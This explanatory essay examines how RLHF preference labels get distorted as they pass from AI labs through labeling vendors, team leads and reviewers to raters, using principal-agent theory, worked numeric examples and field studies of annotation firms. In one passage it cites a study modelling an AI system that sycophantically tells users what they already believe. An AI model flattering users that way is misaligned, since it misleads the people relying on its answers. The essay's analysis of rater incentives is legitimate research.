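# From AI lab to labeling vendor to individual rater: how judgments are distorted along the chain

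## How a rating travels from the lab to the rater and back

AI labs, the companies that train language models, depend on people to judge what the models write. These people, called raters, compare two answers to a question and record which is better, grade single answers, or write the criteria for grading them. Older research on image labeling calls them annotators. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI hire raters directly or through vendors, firms that recruit and manage raters and sell their work. The lab is the vendor's client, and the vendor's managers, team leads and reviewers stand between the client and the rater.

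That distance matters because a lab trains on the record of a judgment. If the record differs from what the rater thought, or the rater answered a slightly different question from the one the lab intended, the lab may have no way to notice.

### What the lab is buying

Most of these judgments are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's choices between answers. Raters make preference comparisons, judging which of two answers is better. The lab then trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, the lab trains the chatbot to write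 answers that score well. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage, so a slant in their recorded comparisons becomes a slant in the scores, and training pushes the chatbot toward it.

Labs now use rubrics as well as comparisons. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, often written by professionals in the relevant field. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the resulting reward as a weighted sum of the answer's scores on each criterion. If a medical rubric gives five points for naming a drug interaction and two for plain language, an answer that names the interaction but isn't in plain language earns five of seven. In an experiment for *Autorubric* (2026), researchers took 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, had a Gemini model grade the answers, and trained a small Qwen model on the grades.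 The Qwen model's mean score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This probably overstates the improvement a little, since the researchers used the same prompts to pick the best version of the model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that human-written rubrics are scarce in medicine and science, so its researchers had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers.

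With a rubric, the human judgment happens earlier, when someone writes the criteria. Those criteria determine how every answer to the prompt is scored, so pressure on the rubric writer can affect more scores than pressure on someone making a single comparison.

### Down the chain

Few labs publish how they collect this data. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert names the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA as the best public examples. We can use them to follow a comparison through most of the process.

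A rating starts with a researcher at the lab, who chooses the prompt, the answers and the question for the rater. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA took prompts that real people had typed into chatbots, had two different models answer each one, and asked raters to place the pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale had no midpoint, so a rater who found the answers equal had to favor one or declare neither valid, and justify the choice in a sentence or two. The researchers also wrote guidelines, which required raters to check, for example, whether code had enough comments.

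Lambert estimates that a typical contract with a vendor costs the lab about $500,000 and delivers the data in several batches, with much of the early data thrown out as the goals and method narrow. The lab and the vendor agree on detailed instructions for each task, which outsiders normally don't see.

At the vendor, a project manager turns the guidelines into a job for many people. NVIDIA sent its general, scientific and programming comparisons to the vendor Scale AI and its comparisons in thirteen other languages to another vendor, Translated. Together the two vendors supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. The manager also hears from the client. *SAM 3* (2025), which documents the labeling behind an image model from Meta, describes weekly meetings with the vendor, a chat thread, and a spreadsheet in which the researchers ruled on ambiguous cases. The researchers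 updated the guidelines frequently. Each change has to go through the vendor before it reaches the raters.

The last person to pass on instructions is usually the team lead, the vendor's first-line manager, who also answers raters' questions. HumanSignal, which makes labeling software, tells users of its guide to follow the protocols their team lead provides. So a rater who is unsure asks someone who may know only second- or third-hand what the lab intended.

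The rater sees the prompt, the two answers and the guidelines, but often doesn't know who the client is. NVIDIA's raters could search the web but could not use language models. They decided only the label and the written reason. The vendor mostly decides the pay. Meta's vendor set an hourly wage, and Scale AI, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), based pay on the project, the skills it needed and the local cost of living. Pay varies widely. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), a doctoral student recounts earning $100 an hour writing hard questions for OpenAI, after reading reports that contractors elsewhere got $1 to $2.

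### Back up the chain

A finished label goes first to a reviewer, a worker who checks, corrects or rejects other people's ratings. In HumanSignal's software, the reviewer can see who labeled a task and can fix the label immediately. The reviewer does not see how long the rater hesitated or what the rater would have said if nobody were checking.

Vendors often combine several such checks. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI gave every label at least two human reviews plus automated checks, then NVIDIA ran its own checks and kept 37,120 samples. *StarFlow* (2025), a project on turning sketches into workflows, used 24 workers in India and put each label through at least three review stages. In *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), a project on marking personal information in text, a quality team and then quality managers inspected the work, and raters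 were retrained on their common errors. Retraining makes sense for that task because items such as phone numbers have a correct label, but in preference comparisons it can teach raters the reviewer's taste.

Dataset papers seldom report how vendors pay reviewers and team leads, though it bears directly on what those people have reason to pass up.

The lab filters the ratings again after delivery. NVIDIA had three to five raters judge each pair of responses independently, and it discarded the pair if any rater had marked both responses invalid. Otherwise it kept the three judgments closest to one another. If those three differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair; if not, it rounded their average. Suppose five raters give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favor the second response. The lab keeps 2, 2 and 1 and records a 2, so the reward model trains on a clear preference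 for the second response. The recorded score does not reflect that two of the five raters favored the first response, one of them strongly. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in the finished data (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and credit this partly to the filtering.

The vendors may also have influenced the ratings. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer plainly better, while Translated's more often hedged. The lab had all the labels but had to guess what its vendor had told the raters. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI might have trained its raters, openly or implicitly, to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation fully fits. The programming prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones and still drew firm judgments. Scale AI's raters had also labeled the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference,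 where judgments cluster near a tie.

### Hidden action, hidden information and the middle tiers

Economists call this arrangement a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has information or aims that the principal cannot fully observe. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided such problems into two types. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does and cannot work it out from the result, because the result depends partly on chance. Arrow's example is a patient who cannot tell how diligent the doctor has been. With hidden information, the principal may see what the agent does but cannot tell whether it was the right thing to do, because the agent knows something the principal does not. Arrow's example is a factory in a planned economy that understates how much it could produce so that it gets an easier target.

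The lab cannot see whether a rater read the two answers to the end, which is hidden action, or what the rater really thought of them, which is hidden information. The second problem can occur without the first, since a rater can read with great care, form a definite opinion and report a different one.

Arrow granted that the models of the day left out a good deal, including judgments by superiors based on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance, and penalties other than lost pay, such as dismissal and loss of reputation. Both omissions matter for raters, because their work is hard to score and they may be easy to remove from a project.

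In a labeling chain, the project manager is an agent to the lab and a principal to the team leads, and each team lead is an agent to the manager and a principal to the raters. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, treated such structures as nested principal-agent relationships and argued that the people in the middle add a problem, because they can side with those below them. In Tirole's illustration, a worker makes parts, an engineer samples them for faults, and the owner sees only that parts arrive. If the owner pays the engineer a flat wage and no side deals are possible, the engineer has no reason to lie. But if the engineer can make a private deal with the worker after signing with the owner, any penalty for reported faults gives the two of them a reason to hide faults and share the gain. In this extreme case, the owner learns nothing from the engineer, no matter how much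 the owner pays.

Tirole noted that the result weakens once the owner can observe something else that tracks quality. Labs often can, and NVIDIA and Meta both inspected labels themselves. But the mechanism doesn't require bribes. Tirole expected most such favors to be non-monetary and cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that French foremen sided with their workers and told their superiors little. A team lead and raters who all want a batch to pass are in a similar position.

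Buyers may hear little from the people below them in the chain. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who had commissioned AI data work on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They report that information mostly flows in the buyers' favor and that buyers judge workers by proxies such as qualification tasks. These platforms are looser than a managed vendor, so the findings apply to the large labs only by analogy.

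### Four distortions, and honest disagreement

Along such a chain, four things can separate the delivered label from a careful and candid answer to the lab's question.

- Instruction drift: the instructions change on the way down. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, lists this among its error types as "misaligned hand-offs" between client, quality and labeling teams. "By the time they reach annotators, the instructions are incomplete or altered," one participant said. The rater may be diligent and sincere and still answer the wrong question.
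- Low effort: the rater skims, guesses, or picks the longer answer because it looks more helpful. This is hidden action, and tiredness or a short time limit can produce it as easily as laziness.
- Deference: the rater forms an opinion and reports what a superior or the client seems to want. This is hidden information, and it needs no explicit order, only a belief about what the people above will accept.
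- Filtered dissent: the rater reports an honest minority view, and someone higher up corrects it, discards it or never passes it on. NVIDIA's published rule for dropping outliers does this in the open, for a defensible reason. A reviewer who overwrites a label may do it where the lab cannot see.

All four differ from honest disagreement, in which careful people who understood the question prefer different answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise, meaning mistakes and inconsistency, from preference ambiguity, where no single correct preference exists, as when one reader likes a detailed answer that another finds verbose. Such cases are a substantial part of labeling research. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) reviewed 346 papers and classed 99 as mainly about subjective matters like toxicity, sentiment and safety.

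Honest disagreement and low effort can look almost the same to someone checking a rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges some share of comparisons carefully and guesses at random on the rest, and an expert who checks the rater by labeling the same pairs. If 95% of careful people, including the expert, would choose the first answer in a pair, a fully careful rater matches the expert about 90% of the time and a rater who always guesses matches 50% of the time. On a closer pair, where careful people split 60 to 40, the careful rater matches the expert only 52% of the time, while the guesser still matches 50% of the time. For three of the four real datasets they examined, Liu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones with reasonable confidence.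 A company that could afford this much checking might as well have the experts do the rating, but it would then need someone to assess the experts.

One proposed remedy is to show a rater the same comparison twice without saying so. Careful raters mostly repeat their answer, whatever their tastes, while raters who choose at random do so half the time. The test is well suited to detecting low effort, but it would miss deference entirely, because a rater who always reports what the reviewer wants to see will give the same answer both times.

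## Why a rater judged by a reviewer reports the reviewer's opinion

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), an article about firms in general, that a sensible attempt to make people work hard can make them deferential.

### Paying for effort when nobody learns the answer

*Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, simplifies Prendergast's model. A boss needs an estimate of some number X, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can study the problem and produce an estimate S, which tends to be more accurate the harder the worker studies. The boss also has a rougher estimate, B, and nobody will ever learn X itself.

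The boss wants the worker to study hard. If X were eventually revealed, the boss could wait and pay for accuracy. But X is never revealed, so the boss can only compare S with B, and pays more the closer S is to B. This is reasonable because both estimates track X, so a worker who studies harder will on average produce an estimate closer to the boss's.

Things go wrong once the worker can learn something about B. A small calculation shows how much this matters (the numbers are for illustration and don't come from Prendergast). Suppose the worker's error has a variance of 1, the boss's error has a variance of 3, and the worker had no firm idea of X beforehand. With no clue to the boss's opinion, the worker's best guess of B is simply S, so trying to match the boss and telling the truth lead to the same report. Now let the worker pick up a hint of what the boss thinks, with an error variance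 of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best guess of B is a weighted average of S and the hint, and the weight on the hint is

(worker's variance + boss's variance) / (worker's variance + boss's variance + hint's variance) = (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 1) = 80%.

The worker knows more about the question than the boss does, but still gives the boss's supposed opinion four times the weight of the evidence. A worse-informed boss increases this distortion, because the worker's evidence is then a poorer guide to the boss's opinion and the worker relies more on the hint about what that opinion is. The boss can't correct for the flattery afterwards without knowing exactly what hint the worker had.

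For a rater, X is which answer is really better, S is the rater's own opinion, and B is the reviewer's opinion. The hints are anything that reveals the reviewer's taste, such as past corrections, chat messages, or examples in the guidelines.

In this model, the wish to conform comes from the pay scheme. A flat wage removes it, but also removes the reason to study hard, because the worker earns the same whatever they report. If the firm links pay to agreement with the boss, workers put in more effort, but some of it goes into guessing the boss's opinion. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers report honestly.

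Prendergast's inefficiency remains even when workers are indifferent to risk. In many other principal-agent models, the problem mostly goes away in that case, because it comes from workers' dislike of pay that depends partly on luck. Firms in those models have to compensate workers for the risk or settle for weaker incentives. Prendergast also predicts that firms will centralize more decisions than they would if nobody wanted to conform. A lab in that position might write longer guidelines or have its own researchers settle more cases, leaving less for raters to judge.

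### A reviewer who likes long answers

Preference comparisons have only two possible labels, so the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose a rater compares a shorter answer with a longer one. Each is equally likely to be better, and the rater picks the better one 75% of the time. A reviewer then judges the same pair and accepts the rater's label if it matches the reviewer's own choice. The reviewer favors longer answers, picking the longer one 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse.

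We assume for now that the rater and the reviewer make mistakes independently. This means that if we already know which answer is better, knowing the rater's choice doesn't help us predict the reviewer's.

A rater who reads both answers and thinks the shorter one is better has a 75% chance of being right, in which case the reviewer agrees 40% of the time. The rater has a 25% chance of being wrong, in which case the reviewer makes the same mistake 5% of the time. If the rater reports this opinion, the chance of acceptance is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.3125, or about 31%. If the rater reports the opposite, the chance is about 69%. A rater who thinks the longer answer is better and says so has an 86% chance of acceptance.

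The rater is therefore safer choosing the longer answer, whatever they think of it. Reading the answers does not improve their chance of acceptance. If every rater works this out, the vendor's figures change as follows.

| | Raters report what they think | Raters always pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reviewer | 58.75% | 77.5% |
| Agreement between two raters | 62.5% | 100% |
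| Labels that are correct | 75% | 50% |

A lab that saw only the first two rows would conclude that quality had risen sharply. But the lab cares about the third row, which nobody in the chain can observe.

The independence assumption affects the exact numbers but not the conclusion. Raters and reviewers often make the same mistakes, for instance when a fluent answer fools both, and that would raise an honest rater's agreement with the reviewer. But this reviewer picks the shorter answer in only 22.5% of pairs, while an honest rater picks it in half. Even if the rater chose it in every pair where the reviewer did, the reviewer would accept only 45% of the rater's votes for the shorter answer, along with all of the votes for the longer one. Agreement could therefore reach 72.5% at most, still below the 77.5% that raters get by always choosing the longer answer.

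A better reviewer would help. If raters are right 75% of the time, they do better by voting honestly once the reviewer wrongly picks the longer answer in fewer than 35% of the pairs where the shorter is better, down from 60%. Better raters wouldn't solve the problem. With the reviewer's error rate still at 60%, even a rater who was never wrong would have only 40% of their votes for the shorter answer accepted, so they would still do better by picking the longer one.

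A pass mark makes the pressure much stronger. If a vendor checked 100 labels per rater and dropped anyone with fewer than 70 matches, an honest rater would pass a little over 1% of the time, and a rater who always picked the longer answer would pass about 97% of the time. (Annotation firms do set accuracy thresholds, though not necessarily this one.) So even if no rater decided to defer to the reviewer, dropping those who failed would soon leave a workforce that mostly shared the reviewer's taste.

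The reviewer in this example is invented, and a real reviewer's slant may be weaker or harder for raters to detect. It takes experiments to find out how much paid participants try to please whoever sets the task.

### Can a better contract restore honesty?

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, a direct reply to Prendergast, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show that a firm can in theory write what they call an integrity contract, under which the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully, and the firm loses nothing. They attribute the trade-off between effort and honesty to poorly designed contracts.

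The length example shows roughly how this could work, although its scheme is much cruder than a general theory of contracts. Suppose the vendor pays $1 when a vote for the longer answer matches the reviewer's, and $4 when a vote for the shorter one does. A rater who thinks the shorter answer is better expects $1.25 for saying so and about $0.69 for saying the opposite. A rater who thinks the longer answer is better expects about $0.86 for saying so and $0.55 for saying the opposite. Both raters earn more by being honest. They also earn more by reading the answers, since an honest rater averages about $1.06 per pair, while one who always picks the shorter answer without reading averages $0.90. Any ratio of the larger payment to the smaller between 2.2 and about 6.3 would keep raters honest.

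But to set those payments, the vendor has to know that its reviewer favors length, and roughly by how much. A vendor that knew this could retrain the reviewer instead. Real reviewers will have several slants, some of which nobody has noticed, and I suspect few vendors set pay this precisely.

In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson raises another objection to the model. If Prendergast were right about what bosses want, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment, because a worker who already knows B has no reason to study. Real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. Hanson suggests they do this because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Such a boss gains by letting the opinion slip while appearing to want independent views. In a labeling chain, a reviewer whose corrections raters constantly dispute may look incompetent to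 the project manager, and the easiest way to avoid disputes is to let raters know in advance what will pass.

A vendor could abolish agreement scores and still have raters who report the reviewer's opinion. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models why an AI system might tell users what they already believe, and finds that this can happen even when nobody rewards agreement, because people scrutinize a report less when it confirms their view. The same logic would apply to a rater whose reviewer opens only the surprising labels. The reviewer would question and perhaps correct a careful vote against the expected answer, but would not read a careless vote for it.

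### When deference does no harm

A rater should sometimes defer to the reviewer. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that a superior's instruction carries information, so a person may reasonably follow it even when it contradicts what they have seen themselves. A generalist who prefers one of two medical answers and learns that a doctor prefers the other should probably switch.

Even then, the lab loses information if the rater silently switches to the reviewer's opinion. Say the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the rater 75%, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they agree on 70% of pairs, and on those the shared answer is right about 96% of the time. On the other 30%, the reviewer is right only 75% of the time, so the lab knows which pairs to check again. If the rater copies the reviewer, the final labels are still 90% accurate, but the two always agree,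 so the lab can no longer tell which pairs are doubtful.

Deferring to the reviewer does even less harm when the task is to apply the client's standard. If a lab has decided that a street name alone doesn't count as personal information, a rater who thinks it should count is still supposed to leave it unmarked. The client's ruling is the correct answer by definition, so agreement with someone who knows the ruling is a fair measure of the work. But the reviewer may not know it. If a reviewer has filled a gap in the guidelines with a personal preference, raters who follow it will apply a standard the client never set, and they can't easily tell the reviewer's preference from the client's ruling.

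### Paying raters for the part that shows

Besides choosing an answer, raters may look up a claim, run code, or notice that the prompt makes no sense. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a job. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in favor of whatever the tests covered.

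In the model, a worker divides time between an activity the employer can measure and one it can't. However the worker splits the hours, the work is no burden up to a certain total, and each hour beyond that is more of a burden than the last. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate times measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing to the employer without the unmeasured activity, the best bonus rate is zero. With a fixed wage, the worker puts in the hours that are no burden and is willing to split them as the employer asks. With any positive bonus rate, every hour spent on the unmeasured activity costs the worker money, so the worker spends all the time on the measured one and the employer gets nothing of value.

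For raters, the measured activities are usually speed and agreement, and the unmeasured ones are careful reading and candor. A bonus for speed or agreement should therefore make raters read less carefully, and the proof suggests that labs needing careful reading should pay a flat rate. For this to apply, raters must be willing to do some careful work without a bonus, which is more plausible for a well-paid specialist than for someone exhausted by an eight-hour queue. Their income also must not depend on their scores even indirectly, because an hourly wage won't protect honesty if a low agreement score gets the rater fired.

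Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise employers to put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, even if the two workers are equally able, and to pay strong incentives only in the first. In many comparison tasks, the same person checks whether code runs and judges which explanation is clearer. A lab could instead have one group check the code, with a bonus for each fault found, and another group on flat pay judge the explanations.

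Their theory also bears on whether a lab should use a vendor at all. They cite research on electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use outside agents elsewhere. By that reasoning, a lab would want to keep preference judgments in-house. Other considerations, such as the need for thousands of raters in dozens of languages, favor using a vendor.

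### Team leads who side with their raters

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave students answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. A team lead can do something similar with much less guilt. In the length example, a lead who noticed that the reviewer preferred fuller answers could raise the team's agreement score by almost 19 points with one message telling raters to do the same. The message might look like good management. Because the raters keep their places and the lead's figures improve, neither has a reason to tell the client.

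This is a mild version of the collusion that Tirole described, in which an engineer and a worker both gain by hiding faulty parts from the owner. Paying raters directly, so that the lead has no money to share with them, wouldn't prevent it if the lead controls shifts or can put in a good word for them. Tirole shows that removing the money makes no difference as long as the two can trade favors the owner can't see.

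Tirole also argues that long relationships make such deals easier to keep, because each side can return a favor later. This is a reason to rotate supervisors or bring in outsiders, and Tirole uses it to partly explain consulting firms and mobile corps of civil servants. In labeling, however, rotating out a lead who has spent months on a project may remove the only person who remembers why the guidelines changed. Tirole also predicts that organizations will fall back on impersonal rules and give the people in the middle less discretion. Fixed agreement thresholds are rules of this kind, but they bring back the problem that Prendergast identified.

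Reviewers can also collude with raters by agreeing not to check their work. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who agrees in advance to stop monitoring in return for a favor. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. That may hold when a reviewer can spot a missing label at a glance, but it is less likely to hold when the reviewer must read two long answers to find out whether the rater read them.

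Checking the reviewers can recreate the problem one tier up. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions can turn the supervisors into yes-men. If a senior reviewer audits the reviewers by redoing a sample of their work, each reviewer has an incentive to report what they expect the senior reviewer to think. Raters then have to guess what their reviewer believes the senior reviewer thinks.

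*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) studies a related case, in which workers review one another and a single trusted supervisor reviews a few of them. If all the other workers give the same answer to every task, a worker does better by giving that answer too whenever a review by one of them is more likely than a review by the supervisor. If the supervisor can review 20 of 1,000 workers, a worker has a 2% chance of being reviewed by the supervisor. The paper proposes arranging the workers in tiers, so that the supervisor reviews the top tier, the top tier reviews the next, and so on. Each tier then has a reason to be truthful because the tier above it is truthful. The scheme depends on the supervisor having the right answer. If the supervisor prefers long answers, the same arrangement will pass that preference down to the bottom tier.

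### Two models of bonuses for raters

All of these theories predate RLHF or concern other kinds of work. Two models from 2025 deal specifically with preference data, and both describe how well a company can motivate raters by inspecting a sample of their labels and paying a bonus.

In the first, by Liu and colleagues, the rater chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is the share of pairs they judge properly. Care takes effort, and each further bit takes at least as much as the last. The company gains from careful labels but can't see how careful the rater is. It inspects n labels, and each passes with probability (1 + c × care) / 2, where c measures how informative the check is. If c is zero, labels pass half the time regardless of care, so the company learns nothing from the check.

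The researchers then compare what the company achieves with what it could achieve if it saw the rater's care directly. As the number of inspected labels, n, grows, a pass-or-fail bonus shrinks this gap in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Pay that rises steadily with the share of labels that pass shrinks it in proportion to 1/n, and no other kind of contract can improve on that rate. Going from 100 inspected labels to 400 would cut the gap to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and to 25% under the steadily rising pay. The bonus does worse because it depends more on luck. A little extra care changes the outcome only for a rater close to the pass mark, so raters aim somewhat above it, and some who work well still miss the bonus.

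c matters at least as much as the number of inspections. It is 0.81 on pairs where careful people split 95 to 5, but 0.04 on pairs where they split 60 to 40. By the paper's formula, a company that wants raters to be careful 90% of the time would need to inspect roughly 870 times as many of the 60-to-40 pairs as of the 95-to-5 pairs. This is why Liu and colleagues prefer to check raters by repeating comparisons.

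*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different check. The company mixes golden questions, whose answers it already knows, into the rater's tasks. It then estimates which level of care would make the rater's answers most likely, and pays a bonus if that estimate passes a test. The gap again shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). An ordinary statistical test improves much faster with more data, but what it tests doesn't change its behavior in response. The model implies that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like normal tasks. In an experiment with paid participants on the survey platform Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed raters' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which option to select.

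Neither model includes a vendor. The company inspects the labels and pays the rater itself, so there is no team lead to pass on tips and no reviewer with figures to protect. Both models also assume that a rater's only fault is guessing at random, so they leave out the rater who studies the checker's taste.

The length example shows how such a rater can earn the full bonus without reading anything. Suppose the company uses the reviewer in that example as its expert. Fully careful and honest raters match the reviewer 58.75% of the time, so c is 0.175. A rater who always picks the longer answer matches 77.5% of the time, so the formula puts their level of care at 3.1, on a scale that ends at 1. Repeating comparisons wouldn't expose this rater either.

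Golden questions would catch this rater if the company included enough pairs in which the shorter answer was clearly better and took the correct answers from someone other than the reviewer. They would be less useful against a rater who judged the clear cases honestly and deferred to the reviewer on the close ones. Golden questions need near-certain answers, so they can't cover the pairs on which careful people disagree, where a rater has the most to gain from guessing what the reviewer thinks.

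## Annotation firms in Argentina, Bulgaria and India

Economic theory suggests why a reviewer or team lead might distort a label. To learn what they actually do, researchers have to observe annotation firms from the inside or interview their staff at length. Most of this research concerns image labeling.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork in mid-2019 at two firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, some of them at other companies. Both firms hired people from poor or vulnerable groups. The Buenos Aires firm paid about 200 workers regular salaries at the legal minimum, $1.70 an hour. The Sofia firm had three salaried employees and around 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, whom it paid per picture or per label.

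### Damaged cars, a gas station and faces

In the first project, a Spanish client sent the Sofia firm photographs of damaged cars. The client wrote the categories and supplied step-by-step instructions, example pictures and its own labeling software. An annotator picked the damaged part from a list, drew an outline around the damage, and classified its type and severity.

People can disagree about where a dent ends or how bad it is. An annotator called Ali (the researchers use code names) dealt with such cases. He picked the team, translated the instructions for those with little English, answered questions on Slack and reviewed finished pictures every day. If annotators drew poor outlines or were inconsistent, he called them into the office and worked through examples with them. The founder, Eva, did the final check and handled all contact with the client.

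Ali settled most of the ambiguous cases without knowing what the labels were for. Eva believed the client was building an app for reporting damage to insurers, but she wasn't certain. Ali therefore couldn't judge which mistakes would matter to the client. He could only make the annotators consistent with one another and with his own reading of the instructions. Eva told the researchers that she valued these meetings because problems with labels come less from laziness than from people interpreting the requirements differently. Severity ratings are indeed useless if each annotator uses a different scale. But if the whole team adopts the same wrong reading, its agreement score will be just as high.

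The second project was a trial at the Buenos Aires firm. A large local company had asked several vendors to count and classify the vehicles entering a gas station, and planned to hire the best. This time the client left the categories to the vendor. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team lead and a quality analyst worked with an hour of video. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. The annotators then proposed pickups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team lead and quality analyst approved them. The work raised questions such as whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. The reviewer, Elisabeth, said they weren't used to this kind of ambiguity.

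She also said that annotators normally took questions to the reviewer, who asked the team lead, who asked the quality department, which asked the client. The client had the final say. In the trial, the team had little guidance from the client. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, the quality analyst.

Miceli and colleagues conclude that the team was asking what the client would want instead of what the data contained. This deference was fairly harmless, because the team was designing a product for a customer, and whether SUVs should count as cars depends on what the customer plans to do with the count. Elisabeth's experience on an earlier project is more worrying. She had been sure that she was following the client's instructions correctly until the client rejected her work, and she concluded that she had been "wrong all along". She may have been, but an annotator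 who takes every correction as proof of a mistake will never tell a client that its instructions were misleading.

The third project took place in Sofia, where a local computer vision company wanted phone photographs labeled to train a facial recognition model. In an email, the company told annotators to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex, age band and ethnicity, choosing from "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". The annotators also added five keywords of their own to each picture.

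The annotators reported no ambiguity. When the researchers asked Ali how he could tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in around her eyes and said everything was clear. Nobody on the team had brought him a question. Eva said that when in doubt, the firm would ask the client and usually obey, because their interpretation was "usually the one that makes sense".

In fact the instructions had obvious gaps. A two-year-old fitted both "baby" and "boy or girl", and none of the seven ethnicities plainly covered people from the Middle East, where nearly all the firm's annotators came from. Miceli and colleagues argue that workers come to see a client's categories as natural and so stop questioning them. Prendergast's yes-men, by contrast, have their own opinion but report one closer to the boss's. If Ali was sincere, he had no objection to hide, so paying him to be honest would have changed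 nothing.

He may also have been polite. Eva had suggested whom the researchers should interview in Sofia, most of those people spoke limited English, and another informant translated some of the interviews. Freelancers in that position might well call the work easy even if they didn't think so. Anna, an intern at the firm, suspected that clients would prefer a vendor "that doesn't ask too many questions". We can't tell from the interviews whether the annotators accepted the categories or just kept quiet about them.

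The researchers asked people at both firms, and managers at similar firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, what quality meant. They all described some version of doing what the client expects. That definition could in principle work for a lab that wants honest preferences, since honesty is then what the client expects. But a reviewer who can't see whether a preference is honest can still compare it with a guess about which answer the client would like.

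### Targets that rise once people meet them

For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, ten industry managers in several countries and 12 AI practitioners who used labeled data. All the annotators had degrees, mostly in engineering, and most labeled images for self-driving cars.

Team leads set each annotator's daily target from past projects and the client's deadline, or from a trial. In some trials, the best performer, an average one and the worst labeled a sample, and in others a whole team did. Their average output became the target. The annotators had no say, and some of the team will usually be unable to meet a target set at the average.

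Firms commonly raised the target as soon as most annotators could meet it. One annotator remembered the daily target rising from week to week, from 30 images to 40, 50 and finally 65. In an eight-hour day, that reduces the time for each image from 16 minutes to a little over seven.

An annotator who expects success to bring a higher target has a reason to work slowly, especially during the trial, just as Arrow's factory manager has a reason to understate what the factory can produce. Annotators instead told Wang and colleagues about working longer hours. One worked ten or eleven hours a day to deliver a project early, and none of those the researchers asked received extra pay for extra time.

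These annotators had fixed salaries, and those who regularly met their targets got praise but no bonus. They still had some reason to conform, unlike workers on a flat wage in the previous section's models, because they had to redo rejected images, and the redone images did not count toward the day's target. At seven minutes each, redoing five images would take more than half an hour. An annotator who disagrees with a reviewer can save that time by giving the label the reviewer expects in the first place.

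*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that clients pushed targets up at two outsourcing centers in India, where one of the researchers spent 160 hours in 2022. Before starting a new kind of task, the team labeled a sample for about an hour and proposed a rate, which the client had to approve. On one mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client wanted 60 to 70. A senior manager complained that clients didn't acknowledge that repetition wears people down and that nobody can keep up the first hour's pace all day.

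Managers could argue for a lower target, but they were also asking the same clients for more work. Clients paid either for a volume of tasks, such as 50,000 a day, or for a number of full-time annotators. Faster work lowers the vendor's costs if the client pays by volume and gets the client more labels for its money if it pays by headcount, so someone above the annotator has a reason to want speed in both cases.

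### What an accuracy of 98% means

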